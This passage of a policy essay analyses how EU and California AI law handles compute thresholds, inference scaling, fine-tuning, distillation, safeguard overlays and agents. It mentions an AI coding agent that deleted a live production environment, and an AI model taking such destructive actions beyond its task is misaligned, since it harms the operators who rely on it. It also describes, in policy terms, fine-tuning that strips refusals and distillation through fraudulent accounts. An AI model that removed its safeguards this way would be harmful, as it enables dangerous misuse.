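Ord argues that the consequences for governance depend on where developers put the extra inference. If they put most of it into deployment, someone has to pay for it at every use. If a new model needs a hundred times the usual inference to perform at its best, the chips that trained it can handle only 1% as many tasks at once as they could with an equally capable model that needs the usual amount. The first systems to match a person at some job may cost more than the person does, which would give governments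 time to study them. But inference can be spread across many data centers, so officials who watch only the largest ones would learn less. Some capable models would also stay below the training thresholds.

Developers can use inference during training to improve a model's weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It began with an untrained network that suggested moves and evaluated positions. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times before each move, so the network played better with search than alone. The developers then trained the network to predict what the network and search would do together, and repeated the process with the improved network.

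After 36 hours of training, the program had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Its final Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, using the same weights. The network played at a professional level by itself because of the inference the developers had run during training. Search at run time still added 2,130 points, a gap at which the weaker player should expect to win about one game in 200,000.

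Nobody had shown by late 2025 that this cycle works for language models, and Ord thinks it may stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics. If it did work, a company could make its best model much stronger without outsiders knowing. The EU would count the compute, but Ord points out that EU oversight depends on the company placing the model on the European market. California's reports on internal use do not depend on a release, but they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

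Ord's view of thresholds softened over the year. In the first paper, he wrote that inference in deployment "threatens to break this entire approach". In a later technical report for GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that it complicates the approach but that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models trained with a great deal of compute benefit from inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be among them.

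The report considers adding a lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning. That would cover the model in the example. But this training is now routine for leading models, so the lower threshold would in effect become the main one and cover many models that pose little danger. Ord also suggests relying more on capability tests run with large inference budgets. The EU could do this through the Commission's existing power to designate models, but California would have to change its statute.

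### How far inference can replace training

*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi, makes the most direct case that existing law has already fallen behind. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold. The poster also argues that tests run with a fixed reasoning budget go out of date when the developer later allows longer reasoning, and that auditors often can't see a closed model's reasoning or trust that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

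R1 shows that a model well below 10^25 FLOP could match a leading one, but it is weaker evidence that inference in deployment was the reason. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised the score of a sister model, R1-Zero, on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The inference involved took place during training, so the EU and California probably count it as training compute. R1 also benefited from more efficient algorithms.

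One reply to these worries is that extra inference compute helps only with some tasks. AISI found the largest gains in code, hacking and mathematics, where an agent can check its own work, and no gains on HealthBench from going beyond the usual budget. This eases the worry about biological weapons somewhat, since an agent has to wait for laboratory results and may find them hard to interpret. The worry remains for cyberattacks, which are among the catastrophic risks named in SB 53, because an attacker finds out quickly whether code has broken into a system.

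The cost of inference limits large-scale use more than one-off attacks. A company that uses a hundred times as much inference for every answer will multiply most of its running costs by a hundred, so it can't do this for all its customers. An attacker needs only one success, and a run of 50 million tokens costs $250 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. Ord similarly points out in his GovAI report that someone who steals a model's weights to run a large service still has to pay for the inference, but someone who wants help with a single weapon needs very little of it.

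The most important reply is that inference can't make up for a weak model. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training works only on a strong pretrained base. Ord doubted in early 2025 that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, adopt an earlier theoretical model in which training and inference compute multiply each other, so that doubling one makes up for halving the other. Inference then has the same diminishing returns as training, although they are less sure that this holds for AI models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data.

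AISI's results suggest that stronger models gain more from extra inference. If so, long reasoning widens the gap between strong and weak models but leaves their order mostly unchanged, and a filter that picked out the strongest models would still work. However, AISI compared newer models with older ones, and a newer model need not have used more training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the American threshold. The threshold already misses capable models, and inference makes this weakness more serious because those models can do even more when someone pays for a long run.

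### Putting duties on inference

Lawmakers could regulate inference directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to do so, which include monitoring inference, verifying what providers report, and controlling what models may do. Fifteen already have a technical basis in products from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Providers meter tokens for billing, know which account sent each request, limit how fast customers can use a model, and can suspend them. Methods that would let an outsider verify what happened are much less mature. For example, nobody can yet produce a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer when the model is as large as the leading ones.

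A rule needs much more than a technical basis to work. Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines, because it can ignore a commercial provider's meters and filters. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards built into it, although outside controls, such as a separate filter, may survive. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

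Regulating inference would also reduce privacy, because officials would look at what individual people ask, whereas a training threshold has them look at a few companies and their largest projects. Ansari compares monitoring queries to surveilling communications and leaves open whether European privacy law would allow enough monitoring to enforce such rules. Google's cloud service already keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

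Counting tokens without reading them would be less intrusive, but it would reveal little. A run of 50 million tokens could be an attempt to prove a theorem or to break into a hospital's network, and the provider would have to read the content to tell which. A user can also divide the work among several accounts or several providers that don't share records. Legitimate customers will run more long tasks as prices fall, so a token count that looks suspicious one year may be ordinary the next.

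Some of the proposals in *The Inference Gap* would not require anyone to read customers' queries. Caparelli Piochi would have providers declare the longest reasoning they allow in a single call and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. An agent may make hundreds of calls on one task, so the declared figure would understate what it can do, but a regulator could set the test budget for a whole task instead. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account when they assess models in the top tier. A model such as DeepSeek-R1, trained with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would face that requirement only if the Commission designated it to that tier.

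## Original, modified and distilled models

A compute threshold applies to a model, so a regulator has to know what counts as a separate model. Many developers now modify a model that somebody else trained and offer the result under their own name. If the law treats the result as a new model, the company that modified it is responsible for it. Otherwise the original developer remains responsible, even though it may not know the modified version exists.

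### What a changed model inherits

Fine-tuning starts from the source's weights and usually shifts them only a little. The new model keeps nearly all of the source's knowledge, but its tone, or its willingness to answer dangerous questions, can change a great deal. Continued pretraining goes back to predicting the next token, on a large body of new text such as court judgments or Japanese websites. It can add a lot of knowledge and overwrite some of the old. Merging combines the weights of two models with the same layout, in the simplest case by averaging each pair:

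w = λ × w_A + (1 − λ) × w_B,

where λ is the share given to model A. Merging works best when both models descend from the same pretraining run, and it takes almost no computation.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's answers without copying the teacher's weights. The student can therefore be much smaller, and its developer needs only an account with the teacher's service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This warning is worth taking seriously partly because the developer chooses the questions and can discard any refusals.

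When the European Commission adds up a model's compute for the 10^25 threshold, it traces the weights.

| Technique | Extra compute | Does the EU total include the source's training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Usually tiny | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | From a small share of the original to more than the original | Yes |
| Merging | Almost none | Yes, for every model merged |
| Distillation | Generating the teacher's answers and training the student on them | No |

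Merging two models can produce one in the top tier even though neither original was. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the threshold, but a model made by averaging them has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. The guidelines don't specify whether to count a pretraining run twice if both models came from it.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that somebody can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't say when that person becomes the provider. In the Commission's view, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is

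compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same text takes more compute when the model is larger. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The number of parameters cancels in the comparison, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that is more than 5 trillion additional tokens.

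A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original is in the systemic-risk tier, this fallback is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as the rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. The fallback can be far stricter than the true threshold. For an original trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the true threshold is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly fifty times the fallback. When a developer keeps its training compute secret, some customers who modify its model can therefore become providers even though they are below the true threshold.

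Becoming a provider often brings only light duties. The modifier's technical documentation need only describe the change, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the new data. The Act's open-source exemption can remove some of these duties. The duties are much heavier if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier must meet all of the tier's requirements.

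In 2025 the European Commission expected few modifications to reach the line, and its questions and answers on the guidelines refer to "exceptional circumstances". A likely candidate is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor released in March 2026. Users noticed that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed this, and Moonshot said that Cursor had used its model under an authorised commercial partnership. Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If his figure counts compute as the guidelines do, the modification took about three times as much compute as the original, or about nine times the Commission's line.

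The original developer can use just as much compute to change its own model without creating a new one. The Commission counts everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model. Under the Commission's preliminary guidelines, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an original provider's changes could also have produced a distinct model if they used enough compute. The final compute threshold applies only to downstream actors, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick.

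The European Commission gives legal certainty as its reason for the rule, since developers change their models constantly and nobody can yet say which changes should matter. But under the rule, a product with a new name can legally be an old model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission accepts that this grace period can cover a release made today if it descends from an older pretraining run. Outsiders may be unable to check whether the grace period applies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

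It can also be unclear who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the customer supplies the data but the developer holds the weights. The Commission decides such cases one by one, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### A costly change and a cheap one

Suppose a model with 10^10 parameters was pretrained on 6 × 10^12 tokens, using 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A company then trains it on another 2.5 × 10^12 tokens of ordinary web text, similar to its original training data. This takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 42% of the original compute, so the company crosses the threshold. If loss falls with compute at the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as an example, 42% more compute lowers it by less than 2%. The company could argue that the change isn't significant, since the criterion is only indicative, but writing the documentation may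 be easier.

Suppose a frontier model has 4 × 10^11 active parameters and was pretrained on 5 × 10^13 tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone then fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, chosen to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. This takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or one five-millionth of the pretraining compute. The fine-tuning adds no new knowledge, but the model will now answer dangerous requests from anyone. To reach the one-third threshold, the modifier would have to use more than a million times as much compute.

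The Commission's general test might still cover the second modifier, because removing safeguards can significantly change a model's systemic risk. However, a developer can check the compute threshold with one division, while the general test requires a judgment on which lawyers could disagree. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) raises the same objection to compute triggers for modifiers, and adds that a developer can stop fine-tuning just below the threshold or design the training to use less compute. Its table of alternatives includes a trigger based on the amount of fine-tuning data, which might track risk somewhat better but would also miss the 10,000 examples.

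In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg would sort modifications to models by kind instead. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that they count system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and substantial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. This rightly treats the removal of safeguards as substantial, but it would also cover a company that used a little reinforcement learning to make a model more polite. Someone would also still have to decide when fine-tuning becomes substantial.

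The Act's rules for AI systems already depend on purpose and risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant and becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model.

### Whether successive changes add up

A company might modify a model three times in a year, using 15% of the original compute each time. The total is 45%, but no single change reaches a third. The guidelines do not settle whether the company has become a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out this gap and advises modifiers to keep a running total, because other parts of the Act refer to a model's whole life cycle and to cumulative compute.

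The question is harder when several companies modify the same model in turn. If the "original model" means the model as each company received it, each can add just under a third of the total training compute so far. After three companies, the total could be almost (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, times the initial training compute without any of them exceeding the threshold. If it means the model at the start of the chain, later companies reach the threshold with less added compute, but no company has to count the compute that others added.

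A small addition of compute can also move a model above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without giving it a provider in that tier. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company used only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the first company never made a model above the threshold. The Commission could still find the change significant, or designate the model.

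When a modification falls below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the documentation accurate. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name. The firm suggests contracts that require customers to report their modifications. This can work for customers of a closed model, but a developer that has put its weights online may not know who has them.

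### California's two approaches

SB 53 settles part of the counting question by including the compute a developer uses for its own later changes in the model's total. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then improves it twice, using 6 × 10^24 each time, has used 1.02 × 10^26 in total, which is over the threshold.

The statute does less to regulate other people's changes. On the most natural reading, the person who removed the safeguards in the example is not a frontier developer, because they used only 2.4 × 10^19 operations. Two companies that each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model might also fall outside the law, even though the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26.

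California had earlier considered a stricter approach in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill had a separate category for derivatives of the largest models. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result would generally have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep both its model and the derivatives from causing or enabling catastrophic harm.

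SB 1047 would have made the original developer plan for cheap modifications. This makes some sense, because the developer decides whether to release the weights and can test beforehand how easily the safeguards can be removed. Critics replied that the bill would have made open-weight developers responsible for strangers they could not supervise. SB 53 dropped the category, so once again no one was clearly responsible for cheap modifications.

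### Why a student's compute misleads

A modified model carries its source's weights, so a regulator can add the source's training compute to its total. A distilled model has its own total, which can be very low relative to its capabilities. Suppose a teacher model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating 10^12 tokens of answers with it takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a student model with 10^10 parameters on those answers takes another 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Even if the answers stay private and the EU counts the compute used to generate them, the student's total is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 5% of the European threshold.

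The student can learn with so little compute because the teacher has already found good solutions. A model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts must generate about a thousand attempts, on average, to find one worth learning from. The teacher may produce a good solution on its first try because it has already been trained to the point where good solutions are common, and the compute used for that training is counted only in the teacher's total.

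A project from November 2024 shows how little data this can take. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At an illustrative 2,000 tokens per example, one pass through the data would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. The new model got its weights from Alibaba and some of its reasoning habits from OpenAI, but the one-third rule would compare the new training only with Alibaba's.

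None of the laws in this comparison counts the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission expressly excludes it, even when a company distils its own model, and SB 53 doesn't mention it. New York has dropped its clause on distilled models. Counting the teacher's compute would not work well. A teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would add that full amount to the student's total whether the student was trained on 5,000 answers or 5 billion, and the student's developer rarely knows how much compute was used to train a closed teacher. The web also contains so much AI-written text that almost every new model has unintended teachers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs but that its web data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

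Anthropic says leading developers routinely distil their own frontier models into smaller, cheaper ones. The EU then has to decide whether the smaller model is a version of the original or a new model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the smaller model is a version of the original, the top-tier duties extend to it, but if it is new, its own compute may leave it far below the threshold.

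### The dispute between American and Chinese developers

Distillation is legal, as AsiaOne notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

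Anthropic's attribution relies on account data, network addresses and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, or tell from the number of exchanges how much the Chinese models gained. But they can use that number to estimate the training compute, which falls far below the EU's compute threshold. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 3.2 × 10^10 tokens. Training a student model with 10^11 active parameters on all of them would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the threshold.

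The American government took up the accusation. In April, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios also argued that distilled models' abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, US officials suggested that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation later that month, according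 to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world. The ministry also says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

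The two sides agree that Chinese developers use distillation but disagree about how much it has helped them catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice is widespread, which is compatible with either account.

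A regulator would have trouble finding out whether a particular model was a student. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold. For safety, a student's abilities matter more than how it acquired them. In September Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. The security agencies had named Z.ai in their advisory, but a model that can break into computer networks is equally dangerous if its developer trained it without using Claude.

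## Models, applications and agents

The rules described so far apply to models, but the EU AI Act has separate rules for applications, which it calls AI systems. Developers now put much of a product's ability, and many of its safeguards, into software outside the model, which makes it harder to tell which rules cover a given danger.

### How the Act came to have two sets of rules

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that covered only AI systems. It classified each system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider supplied it for. Software that ranked job applicants would be high-risk and software that recommended films would not, even if both worked the same way. This suited the AI of the time, because a company usually built a system for one job and could choose the data and tests for that job.

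A model that can do many jobs has no single intended purpose. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, first considered placing duties only on companies that gave general-purpose systems a high-risk use, and not on the systems' suppliers. By 6 December 2022 it wanted to extend adapted high-risk requirements to the suppliers as well. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so ChatGPT had little influence on the Council's position. It had much more influence on the European Parliament, which in June 2023 proposed duties for developers of foundation models regardless of use.

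France, Germany and Italy objected that November. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply a model and wanted codes of conduct for developers instead of binding rules. Supporters of binding rules replied that a company building on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or repair the weights. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed to regulate both systems and models. The rules for systems still depend mainly on how a system is used, and the new rules for models put the heaviest duties on the most capable ones. The Act's article on scope lists providers of systems and providers of general-purpose models separately, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

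### Who must do what

| Party | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model | August 2025 |
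| Provider of any AI system | Avoid prohibited practices; tell people when they are dealing with AI; mark AI-generated content | February 2025 for the first prohibitions, August 2026 for the transparency rules |
| Provider of a high-risk AI system | Risk management, data quality, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and security; an assessment before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system (the organisation that uses it) | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

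A model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. This includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs, and where the training data came from. A company that builds a high-risk application must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help it needs. In the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council expressly added AI models to the components these agreements cover.

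A company that supplies an AI system has no duty to hand over documentation to a customer who turns it into a high-risk system if the company clearly specified that nobody may do so.

The Act requires application builders to tell the model's provider little about their applications. They don't have to say which tools they have connected or how freely the model may use them. Yet the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the risks that come from the model's use.

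### Ability outside the weights

Five common features of AI products make it unclear where an ability comes from or who is in a position to limit it.

| Feature | Where the ability lies | Who can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Partly in the model, partly in the system around it | The system's provider; also the model's provider, if it runs the model |
| Router that chooses among models | In several models and the system that connects them | The company that runs the router |
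| Team of agents | In one system if a single company runs the team, otherwise spread over several | That company; if there are several, nobody controls the whole team |
| Safeguard outside the weights | In the model; the safeguard limits what users can reach | Whoever runs the model |
| Finished product from the model's developer | In a model and a system with the same provider | The developer |

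A scaffold can matter a great deal on long tasks, because small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent must get 50 steps right in a row and succeeds at each with probability 0.95. It finishes 0.95^50, or 8%, of its tasks. Now suppose the scaffold checks every step, notices 80% of the failures and lets the model try once more. The chance of getting a step right becomes

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

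and the agent finishes 0.988^50, or 55%, of its tasks with the same weights. The steps of a real task aren't independent, so the gain may be smaller.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University reported a large effect of this kind in December 2025. Their benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from the original code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. A regulator who had seen only the first score would have greatly underestimated the model's abilities. The model's provider can make the same mistake, since it can test only with the scaffolds that exist at the time. A customer may write a better one a month later.

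When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router to send each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI can change the product's performance by changing how often the router uses the slower model, without retraining either one.

The EU's compute threshold applies to each model separately. Merging two mid-sized models can produce a model above the threshold, but putting a router in front of them leaves both below it. The loophole is small because a router can only choose the better of the available answers, and two mid-sized models rarely match one trained with their combined compute.

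When agents work in teams, it matters who runs them. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes teams controlled by one provider from agents that interact across company boundaries. A chat service that hands a long document to a smaller model is a team of the first kind, and its provider can test the whole arrangement. In the second kind, a customer's travel agent might negotiate with an airline's agent, which calls a bank's agent to take the payment. Each provider can test its own agent, but nobody has tested the combination, and the customer might use a different one next time.

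Lawmakers have begun to treat safeguards outside the weights as a normal way to comply. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, but it exempts a general system whose provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The recitals' examples of such measures include content filters and guardrails that operate while the system runs, as well as training a model to refuse.

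Many model developers also sell finished products and adapt their models to them. OpenAI, for example, has trained versions of its models specifically for Codex, its coding agent. Such a model is trained with the tools it will use in the product, so evaluators may learn little about the model or the product by testing the model without those tools.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

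According to *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez, 2026), Anthropic described the safeguards as an overlay, separate from the weights, that it applies when the model runs. It gave this description when it launched the first versions in June 2026. The overlay includes classifiers, programs that sort requests by how dangerous they look. Fable 5.1 was also a router, because when a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, often answered it instead.

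Anthropic published scores for both 5.1 products in September. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares their scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology and graphics-chip performance. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fourteen. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although none of the tasks was about cybersecurity. Unlike the Princeton comparison, which changed the scaffold, this one changed the safeguards.

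Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they are almost certainly one model under the EU's rules for models. Assuming that model is above the compute threshold, Anthropic has one set of systemic-risk duties for both. It can meet part of these duties with the safeguards, because the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, lists filtering inputs and outputs and restricting access to vetted users as ways to reduce a model's risks. The duties apply because Fable is on the European market, even if no European organisation has access to Mythos. According to paddo, the programme for life scientists admitted only American organisations in September.

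The duties for systems depend on who turns the model into a product.

| Product, if supplied in the EU | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Main system duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable in Anthropic's own chat application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Transparency |
| Fable in another company's recruiting tool | Anthropic | The other company | Transparency now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
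| Mythos in a research tool that a vetted laboratory builds for its own staff | Anthropic | The laboratory | Usually few |
| Claude Security, a code scanner that Anthropic runs on Mythos | Anthropic | Anthropic | Usually few |

Claude Security, a code scanner, shows how a system can give people some of a restricted model's capabilities without direct access to the model. Only vetted users could access Mythos 5.1 directly, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its capabilities powered the scanner, which was available to every customer with a Claude Enterprise account. These customers could see the weaknesses the scanner found in their code but couldn't give Mythos instructions.

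It isn't clear where the model ends when a customer uses Fable through an API. The Act's recitals count API access as a way of supplying a model, and say that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. But the API connects the customer to a model, a set of classifiers and sometimes a second model. If that combination already counts as a system, Anthropic is also a system provider for everyone who uses the API.

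The uncertainty matters to a company that builds a recruiting tool on Fable. From December 2027 the company will be responsible for the tool's accuracy, but Anthropic controls the classifiers. In July 2026 users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The written agreement with Anthropic could require notice of such changes, but the company would have to know to ask for it.

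A safety test of only one of the two products would also be incomplete. Anthropic measured the overall risk of the 5.1 model on Mythos, which makes sense because Fable's filters would hide some of what the weights can do. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But tests on Mythos alone would have missed that Fable 5.1, with its fallbacks on, scored slightly lower on alignment than Mythos, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

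### Whether the Act covers agents

An agent can do damage because someone has given it access to something valuable. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, describes an agent that reads a customer's request and issues a refund. Even if the model's provider has met all its duties, the company that connected the model to the payment system can have duties of its own.

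The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, argued early on that the Act's separate rules for models and systems can handle agents. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet (2025) defines an agent technically as a general-purpose model with a scaffold. The rules for models then apply to the model and the rules for systems apply to the whole agent, with responsibilities for both providers and deployers. In its full report in June 2025, the organisation called on the EU to clarify how the Act applies to agents.

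The European Commission has since taken much the same position. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. But access to tools is a feature of the system. A model might qualify because one product gives it many tools, and the designation would then apply to the model in every other product.

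Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), members of The Future Society's own staff, are more critical in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. They accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that its requirements often don't fit them. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that someone can judge their output right or wrong. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct answer. The Act also requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, which is less useful if the agent has already placed an order or transferred money that can't be recovered.

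They also argue that only model providers have to address malicious use, while agent providers have just general cybersecurity duties. This is slightly overstated, because providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the objection holds for most coding and office agents, which are not high-risk. Such an agent can also cause harm without a malicious user. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage.

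Other laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that apply alongside it, including the EU's data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the AI Act's privacy rules assume a fixed set of data collected before release, whereas an agent keeps taking in new information. Data protection law still applies to that information, but it helps less when an agent deletes company files that contain no personal data.

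So both sides agree that the Act covers agents. They disagree about whether it imposes the right duties, and here Gardhouse and Oueslati have the better argument. Of the duties that already apply, the most demanding fall on the model's provider, which often can't see what an agent has access to. The company that gave the agent that access may only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and guidance that deal with agents, rather than a new law. The guidance would come from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For example, a model's provider needs to know which uses of its model in agents it should foresee, and who is responsible when agents together cause harm that none would cause alone.

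Neither the guidance nor the standards were ready when the model rules became enforceable in August 2026. The European Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", and the AI Office has invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security. Members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice at a meeting on 16 November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission had meanwhile asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including the number of incidents and any changes to the companies' safety practices. The model rules therefore already give the Commission some control over agents from the largest developers.

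### One supervisor for both layers

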